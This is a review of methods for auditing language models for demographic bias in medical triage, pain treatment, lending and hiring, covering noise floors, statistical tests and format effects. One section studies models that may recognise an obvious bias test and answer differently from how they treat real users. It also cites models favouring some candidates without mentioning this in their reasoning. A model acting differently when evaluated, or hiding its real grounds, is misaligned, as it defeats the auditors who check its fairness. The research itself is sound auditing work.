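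Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several identity cues that real users would give and reporting the result for each cue separately. The right cues depend on the system. A lender's chatbot may have access to the customer's name and writing style but may never receive a statement of race. A model that reads hospital records may get race from a labelled field, so an explicit label is a realistic cue for testing it.

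### Large differences in emergency cases

Omar and colleagues (2025) ran the largest clinical test of this kind, published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but a different social identity, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups, and advanced imaging, such as CT scans, more often for patients with high incomes.

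These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some point to too much care rather than too little. An unnecessary invasive procedure can injure a patient, and an unneeded mental health referral may mean that a doctor takes a physical illness less seriously. The sixfold ratio alone doesn't show how many patients would be affected, since it could be 2% against 12% or 10% against 60%.

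Some of the same researchers found smaller effects in gastroenterology. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 generated cases, each in 33 identity versions and a control version with no identity. The clearest differences were again in mental health referrals. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for unhoused Black patients as for the control, and about 1.5 times as high for patients with low incomes, unemployed patients and Black transgender women. If the models referred 20% of control patients, odds 1.5 times as high would mean referring about 27% of patients in these groups.

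Tests on real emergency records have also found differences, though not in the direction that disparities in human care would suggest. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave seven older models 12 versions of each of 205 patients' cases, one for each combination of race and sex. On a triage scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5, GPT-4o mini gave White men an average of 3.05 and Native Hawaiian women 2.38. White men had the lowest priority in three of the seven models, tied with Asian men in one of them.

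Lee and colleagues found significant differences in only five models, and none in Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini, although they describe bias as "rampant across all models". Asking the models to reason step by step usually reduced the differences. In GPT-4o mini, it cut the gap between White men and Native Hawaiian women from 0.66 to 0.23 points.

### Little or no difference in pain treatment

US doctors have long given Black patients less pain treatment than White patients, and models could have learned this bias from people. Young and Matthews tested models for bias in pain treatment in two studies. In the first, four open models rated the pain and chose a painkiller in six cases. The second, run in November 2026, covered 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers ran some models with different settings, making 24 configurations, and gave 17 of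 those configurations another 50 cases written by a clinician. They presented each case with patients of four races and both sexes, identified by a label or a name, and compared the results for every other patient with those for the White man.

None of the 1,386 comparisons in the second study was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even before correction, only 25 had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 69 or so expected by chance if there were no real differences.

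The evidence of equal treatment is stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. In the clinician-written cases, the data ruled out a difference in pain ratings of more than a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. For opioids, the first study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The clinician-written cases ruled out gaps of more than 10 percentage points in 229 of 238 comparisons of who was offered an opioid, and in 222 of 238 comparisons of who was offered the high dose. More than half of the configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men, which left little room for other patients to be offered one more often.

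Young and Matthews also applied a less strict correction, separately for each configuration and outcome. Six differences remained significant after this correction, all with explicit labels and in favour of Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

Other evidence on pain is mixed. Young and Matthews cite a 2025 test by a different team, also led by a researcher named Young, in which race and sex had no effect on GPT-4's or Gemini's pain ratings or opioid recommendations in 40 real cases. But *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication. Outside pain care, a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and triage by Vohra and Ravikiran found that names had no statistically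 significant effect after correction.

### Housing, substance use and discharge history

Facts other than race and sex can also prejudice a decision. Aljohani and colleagues took 352 real records from a children's emergency department and added one phrase at a time about race, housing, substance use, past discharges or other circumstances. They told the models to ignore such information when rating urgency, then compared each rating with the one for the original record. The table shows how often the rating changed for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, before any extra training.

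| Phrase added | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| No history of substance use | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Active substance use disorder | 19.9% | 6.5% |
| Previously discharged home in stable condition | 12.8% | 2.6% |
| Previously left against medical advice | 10.5% | 10.2% |

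Adding the label "Black" changed 19% of ratings and adding "White" changed 16%, so most of the effect came from adding any label. An auditor who tested only "Black" might blame race for all of it. The net shift towards lower urgency was 2.0 percentage points for Black patients and 1.7 for White patients. Housing had a much larger effect, moving patients with stable housing a net 17.6 points towards lower urgency and those without it 13.1 points towards higher urgency. The result for substance use is more worrying, because the model lowered the urgency ratings of a fifth of patients with a substance use disorder, and a patient whose rating is too low may wait too long for care.

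The researchers left recent hospital stays, ambulance warnings and concerns about safety at home out of their overall measure of bias because these facts can legitimately change urgency. Adding safety concerns made a third of Qwen2.5-7B's ratings more urgent, which may well be right for a child.

The researchers audited nine models, after dropping a tenth model that gave an unchanged record the same rating in all five runs only 3.7% of the time. Neither size nor medical training guaranteed stability. Across all the added phrases, GPT-OSS-120B and MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical model, each changed about 41% of their ratings, compared with 16% for Qwen2.5-7B. Further training on triage cases reduced Qwen's figure to 5%. Nurses had assigned the ratings used in that training, so the model could have learned their biases even though its ratings became more stable.

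### Why the results disagree

Newer models may be part of the explanation. In the 2024 study *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, GPT-3.5 invented details for some patients because of their race, such as a safari trip in South Africa for Black men. No one has reported anything so crude in the latest pain audit. But that audit also included Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, and detected no bias in it either. The newest OpenAI model in any of these tests is GPT-5.2, so a hospital buying a later one can't rely on these results.

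The characteristics described seem to matter more than the form of the cue. Omar's team stated identity explicitly, but so did Young and Matthews in half of their tests, and they still found only small differences. The pain audit varied only race and sex, while many of the largest effects elsewhere involved housing, income or gender identity. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues with the same pattern, in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority but race didn't.

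The effect of identity also depends on the task. In the clinician-written pain cases, differences between the cases accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings, leaving little for identity to influence. Levartovsky and colleagues found their differences in decisions about whether someone with a bowel complaint also needs a mental health assessment, which depend much more on judgement.

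Statistical choices can explain disagreements about small gaps. The strongest difference in the pain audit had a p-value of about 0.0007. That is striking among the seven comparisons for one configuration and outcome, but chance would produce about one result that strong among 1,386 comparisons. Omar's findings remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice of reference case also matters. Levartovsky and colleagues compared each identity with a case that mentioned none, so their odds ratios may include the effect of adding any label. In the triage audit, adding the label "White" had such an effect.

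Recent models seem to react more to a person's stated social circumstances than to race or sex alone, especially when the decision is discretionary. Giving the models in the pain audit Omar's full set of identities would be a good way to check this. When race made a difference, the models often gave Black patients more care or higher priority. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for bias against minorities, and Young and Matthews suggest something similar, but neither team tested the idea.

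### What the test leaves out

A test that changes only the name on a record can miss bias because real groups differ in more than their names. Suppose a model relies on blood tests to detect infection, and 90% of patients in Group A have had one but only 60% in Group B. Changing the name doesn't change whether a record contains a blood test, so the model may give identical answers and pass with a flip rate of zero. It will still miss more infections in Group B, which only an outcome test on real patients can reveal.

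A case written by an auditor may also be unlike any the model will be given in use. The six cases in the first pain study were a few sentences long, and no clinician reviewed them. When identity was stated explicitly, each case opened with a phrase such as "a 38-year-old Black woman". In a real record, signs of identity may be spread over many pages, along with an address, an insurer and other doctors' opinions of the patient. Young and Matthews also limited the models to a rating, a treatment choice and a one-sentence explanation. They didn't analyse the explanations, so they could have missed an invented detail such as a safari trip.

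Even when an audit starts from real records, the added identity has to be believable for that patient. Aljohani and colleagues added an active substance use disorder with previous treatment to records from a children's emergency department. This is plausible for a teenager, but in a toddler's record it looks like a mistake, so the model's response reveals little about how it treats people who use drugs. The auditor should have clinicians read a sample of the altered records and remove combinations that wouldn't occur.

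Finally, a model can treat everyone equally badly. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the pain audit, showed no significant differences between patients. But it recommended the high opioid dose in more than 90% of its answers to the clinician-written cases, although the clinician chose the low dose in every case. A higher dose isn't always wrong, but a hospital that saw only the counterfactual results would have no reason to check whether the doses were appropriate.

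## Separating bias from noise and from effects of the audit itself

In a counterfactual test, an answer may change by chance rather than because of the patient's identity. The design of the audit can also hide a real gap between groups or create a false one, for example if the auditor always lists White applicants first.

### Why the same input can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each choice. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so identical inputs should get identical answers. Fixing the random seed should also make the answers identical.

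On a typical commercial service, neither setting guarantees this. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the total. A computer may work out (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the order varies because servers process several users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the hardware splits up the sums. An auditor's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at the time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random draws but not these numerical differences.

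The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model picks. Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Yuan and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a small early difference can change the course of a long chain of reasoning. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation mattered for tokens with a probability of about 20% to 80% and hardly at all for those near 0% or 100%. Advice for a borderline patient is therefore more likely to change than advice for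 a clear-cut case.

Server software can avoid the problem by always adding numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test, fixing the order raised the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. Some server software now offers this option, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but customers of commercial services usually can't turn it on. Some services don't let the auditor choose the temperature. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that GPT-5 mini accepts only the default of 1. According to Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for developers, results from its models are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.

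### Measuring the instability floor

An auditor can measure how often a model changes its decision by chance by running the same input repeatedly. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues did this in *Instability Floors* (2026) with a clinical agent, a language model that takes a case through triage, tests, reassessment, prescribing and documentation. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changing anything. Ten runs make 45 pairs per case, so comparing six yes-or-no decisions in each pair gave 4,320 comparisons. The decision differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

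| Decision | Pairs of identical runs that differed |
|---|---|
| Escalate to intensive care | 2.2% |
| Offer any opioid | 2.5% |
| Refer the patient | 7.5% |
| Rate as highly urgent | 7.6% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% |
| Advise caution over controlled drugs | 17.9% |

If an auditor changed the patient's race in this system and 15% of the admission decisions changed, that would be roughly what chance produces. The same figure for intensive care would be far above the floor, so the auditor needs a separate floor for each decision. A high floor can also mean that the question is vague. The researchers gave the model no criteria for caution over controlled drugs, so it may have interpreted the question differently between runs.

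Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same in all ten runs, so the whole floor came from the other 21. An auditor who picks only difficult cases will therefore measure a higher floor than one who picks only clear-cut cases. The number of cases also matters. An earlier version of the study with four cases put the floor at 13.6%.

Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors, so an auditor can't infer a model's floor from its size or from another model's floor.

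A pilot for the same study shows how easily chance can look like discrimination. Changing the patient from a privately insured White man to a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, but sending an identical description changed 5 of 24. The researchers later found that one step of the original version had different wording, so these counts aren't evidence of how the model treated either patient.

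Lowering the temperature to 0 removed all disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. On a model hosted by a commercial service, it cut the floor from 10.0% to 2.4%. Taking the majority answer from five runs cut the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. But unless the hospital makes the same change, the auditor is testing a different system from the one the hospital uses. Suppose a model that answers yes or no recommends a scan in 49% of runs for one patient and 51% for another. At temperature 0, it would always say no to the first and yes to the second, which exaggerates a difference of two percentage points. If the figures were 55% and 95%, it would always say yes to both, which hides a difference of 40 points.

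### Why a flip rate can hide a real effect

It is tempting to subtract the floor from the flip rate and call what remains bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this fails.

Take one case, and let p be the chance that the model offers an opioid to the original patient and q the chance after the auditor changes the patient's identity. Two runs of the original disagree if one says yes and the other says no, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). For the changed version the probability is 2q(1 − q). The average of these two floors is:

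average floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

The decision flips between the two versions if the model says yes to one patient and no to the other:

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (q − p)². Therefore:

expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + (true effect)²

The flip rate exceeds the average floor by only the square of the effect, so a small effect barely raises it. Suppose the chance of an opioid rises from 50% to 60%. The floors are 50% and 48%, which average 49%, and the flip rate is 50%. An effect of 10 percentage points therefore adds one point to the flip rate. In an audit of 400 cases, that is 200 changed decisions instead of 196, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 10.

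Measuring the floor only on the original patient can mislead the auditor even more. In this example that floor is 50%, the same as the flip rate. If the chance of an opioid is instead 60% for the original patient and 80% for the other, the original patient's floor is 48% and the flip rate is 44%. The auditor would see fewer changes than chance seems to produce, although the model treats the two patients very differently. A flip rate at or below this floor is therefore not evidence of fairness.

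### Counting the direction of each change

A signed test finds the effect by counting the changes in each direction separately. When the chance of an opioid rises from 50% to 60%, the model recommends one for the changed patient but not the original in 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of cases. The opposite happens in 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Over 400 cases, the auditor can expect 120 changes towards an opioid and 80 away from it. If identity had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

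This calculation, known as McNemar's test, needs only one run of each version per case and no estimate of the floor, but it needs enough cases to detect an effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which a changed identity raised the chance of a decision by up to 10 percentage points from the rates they measured. The signed test detected the effect in 15% of audits with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300.

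The signed test fails when effects in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that a change of identity raises the chance of an opioid from 50% to 60% in 200 fracture cases and lowers it from 50% to 40% in 200 migraine cases. The fracture cases produce 60 changes towards an opioid and 40 away from it, and the migraine cases produce 40 towards and 60 away. Each direction totals 100, so the test finds nothing, although the model gives one group less pain relief for migraine and the other less for fractures. In the simulations, the test detected such opposing effects only 5% of the time, even with 300 cases.

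Repeating each case many times would reveal such effects, but it takes about 390 runs of each version to reliably detect a 10-point difference in a single borderline case. With fewer runs, an auditor can instead decide in advance which kinds of case might differ and run a signed test on each. The auditor in the example would test fractures and migraines separately and correct for making two comparisons. This method will miss opposing effects that the auditor didn't anticipate.

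### When the format changes the result

Repeating a test doesn't help if the test favours one group. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, and used names to suggest each applicant's race and sex. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Asian applicants scored 0.05 points higher than White applicants. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian applicants came 0.067 places lower. Both gaps are small, and the second is equivalent to dropping one place in about one ranking out of 15. But an auditor who used only ratings would have reported the opposite bias from an auditor who used only rankings.

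Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and medical triage in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They took 12 files for each field from *AgentFairBench* (2026), a public set of test cases, and put 40 different names on each. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the files, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in sets of four. The audit took 40,726 requests, including follow-up tests.

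The researchers planned 36 comparisons before collecting data, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and women) in three fields and three formats. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the reversal didn't appear. There may still be a small advantage in ratings. In lending, the models rated Black applicants 0.045 points higher than White applicants, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. If the 36 comparisons were independent, at least one result that strong would occur by chance a little less than 10% of the time. The hiring ratings showed a similar gap.

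The two studies also used different ranking instructions. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, but they say earlier audits made models rank even identical applications in order. A model that has to choose between identical applications must use some arbitrary rule, which may explain part of the reversal that Lukk found.

One such rule is to favour whoever is listed first. In the hiring, lending and triage rankings, the first-listed person gained 0.11 places. That is about twice the largest effect of race or sex on the same scale, but the difference is too uncertain to show that order matters more. Long lists may make the problem worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that as the number of options grew, models increasingly picked from near the top, even though the right answers were evenly spread.

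An auditor can cancel out this advantage by rotating the order. With four applicants, the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each of them in every position once. But a lender that always sends applications to its model in alphabetical order may give an advantage to communities whose surnames come early in the alphabet, so the auditor should test the lender's real ordering as well as the rotated ones.

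The layout of a test's answer options can change a model's bias score. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models standard test questions about bias in 22 formats, with five runs of each. They varied only how the options looked, such as letters or bullets, and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is fair, one model's score for bias about sexual orientation was −0.145 in one format and +0.005 in another. In a typical comparison, the format explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure. However, with 22 formats and five runs each, chance alone would produce a share of about 19%, and if the scores vary little, even a large share may not matter much.

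By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording their hiring instructions made no difference. With one new wording, Black applicants at first appeared to lose 0.32 rating points relative to White applicants. The researchers then noticed that their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications in this part of the study. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. An auditor who tests only some of the possible combinations should check that each group received equally strong applications.

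### When the model recognises the audit

A model may respond differently to an obvious bias test, such as four loan applications that are identical except for names suggesting different races, than it would to real customers. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among applicants. The typical model split the money equally every time when the requests differed only in names suggesting different races, but only 2% of the time when the requests also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious. The average gap between White applicants and other groups grew from $36 to $121.

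The models gave equal ranks to files that differed only in race. They may have recognised the obvious test and changed their answers, or equal ranks may be the right answer for otherwise identical files. To separate these explanations, Vohra and Ravikiran added sets of four files that differed only in something irrelevant, such as a hobby. The models ranked these files equally every time too. Equal ranks for otherwise identical files therefore don't show that a model is hiding a racial preference. They are also weak evidence of how it ranks applicants who differ in relevant ways, as they nearly always do in practice.

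The auditor can use a disguised test instead. Each set contains a strong file, a weak one and two in between, and the auditor rotates the names so that each file carries names from every group equally often over the whole audit. No single request looks like a comparison of races, but the auditor can still calculate the average effect of race.

Measuring whether a model has recognised a test is difficult. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the requests they had received earlier and asked what each had been for. Given a list of possible purposes, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for all of the obvious tests and 70% of the disguised ones. But they also chose it for 74% of disguised sets in which race and sex didn't vary, so the list seems to have suggested the answer. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89% of the obvious tests and 2% of the disguised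 ones as tests for bias. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. Questions that detected recognition well in one model could do little better than chance in another.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which remarks by models about being tested had only a limited effect on the models' behaviour. But in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found that mentioning gender in a prompt made six open models more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he". Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often reversed the bias those studies had measured.

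Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it is biased. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Karvonen and Marks in which models favoured female and Black candidates in realistic hiring tests without mentioning this in their reasoning. According to *AgentFairBench*, the same researchers found that telling a model not to discriminate worked in bare test prompts but stopped working once they added realistic detail. An auditor should therefore test with files as detailed as those the system will handle.

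### Showing that the test could have found bias

A planted difference is a bias of known size that the auditor adds on purpose to see whether the test detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences in their triage rankings:

| Planted difference | Measured difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

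The audit clearly detected the two larger differences. For the two smaller ones, the estimates were close but the intervals included zero, so the audit couldn't reliably detect effects of the size in dispute.

Changing the recorded answers checks only the statistics. To check the whole test, an auditor could tell a copy of the model to lower the priority of certain names in one case out of ten, then run the full audit on that copy. If the copy passes, a pass for the real model is weak evidence that it is unbiased.

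An equivalence test also gives a bound, the largest gap consistent with the data. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the auditor's chosen limit in both directions, the auditor can report that any gap is too small to matter. If the true gap is exactly at the limit, the risk of wrongly reporting this is 5%.

The higher the instability floor, the more cases an auditor needs to rule out a gap of a given size. Suppose a lender wants to rule out a gap of 5 percentage points in how often its chatbot advises people to apply for a loan, and the auditor tests 400 cases. If 40 answers change, 22 in one direction and 18 in the other, the net gap is 1 point and the interval runs from about −1.6 to 3.6, so the auditor can rule out a 5-point gap. If 200 answers change, 104 in one direction and 96 in the other, the net gap is 2 points, but the interval runs from about −3.8 to 7.8. Ruling out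 a 5-point gap would then take about 1,500 cases, if the net gap stayed at 2 points.

Vohra and Ravikiran used as their limits the gaps Lukk published, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. In hiring, their data ruled out a ranking gap between Black and White applicants larger than 0.052 places, but only after they saw an inconclusive first result and collected five times as much data. The ratings ruled out a gap of the published size in all three fields.

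The smallest gaps that the audit could reliably detect in the rankings were 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, both larger than the limit of 0.067. If a model moved Black patients down one place in one out of every eight triage rankings, the audit would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting this, even before correction for multiple comparisons. The audit therefore can't rule out a ranking penalty of the published size for loan applicants or emergency patients.

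The study has other limits that matter to a hospital or lender. Names were the only cue, and the 12 files cover few of the situations either would meet. The researchers sent each main request once, at temperature 0, and switched off extended reasoning where they could. They acknowledge that their bounds don't account for variation between repeated runs.

### Putting the checks together

An auditor can combine these checks as follows:

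1. Record the exact model version, temperature, reasoning setting and instructions in use, and run the audit with all of them.
2. Define each decision precisely, and choose the smallest gap that would matter before seeing any results.
3. Run a sample of cases about ten times under each identity to measure both floors for every decision. Mix the identities in random order, so that a busy server or a software update affects them equally.
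4. Run the full set of cases and apply a signed test, both overall and for the kinds of case chosen in advance.
5. Use the format in which the system makes its decisions, then try at least one other. Rotate the order of any list, and include disguised comparisons.
6. Plant a difference as large as the smallest gap that would matter, and confirm that the audit detects it.
7. Report the equivalence bound for each decision, including those for which the data were too weak to rule anything out.

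Measuring the noise floor doesn't have to take many model calls. Bellibatlu and colleagues used 800 (16 cases, ten runs per case and five calls per run), although they measured it for only one identity. A small clinic could start with the one or two decisions that would do the most harm if they were biased.

Using the exact settings matters because they can affect decisions more than a patient's identity does. In the pain audit, Young and Matthews found that the same White male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. A result for one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both have the same brand name.

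The version can also change without the customer noticing, because companies often update a model and keep its name. Many offer dated versions that stay the same, but they eventually shut these down. OpenAI, for example, plans to shut down the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. A hospital or lender that relies on an audited version needs to know its shutdown date and leave enough time to test the replacement.
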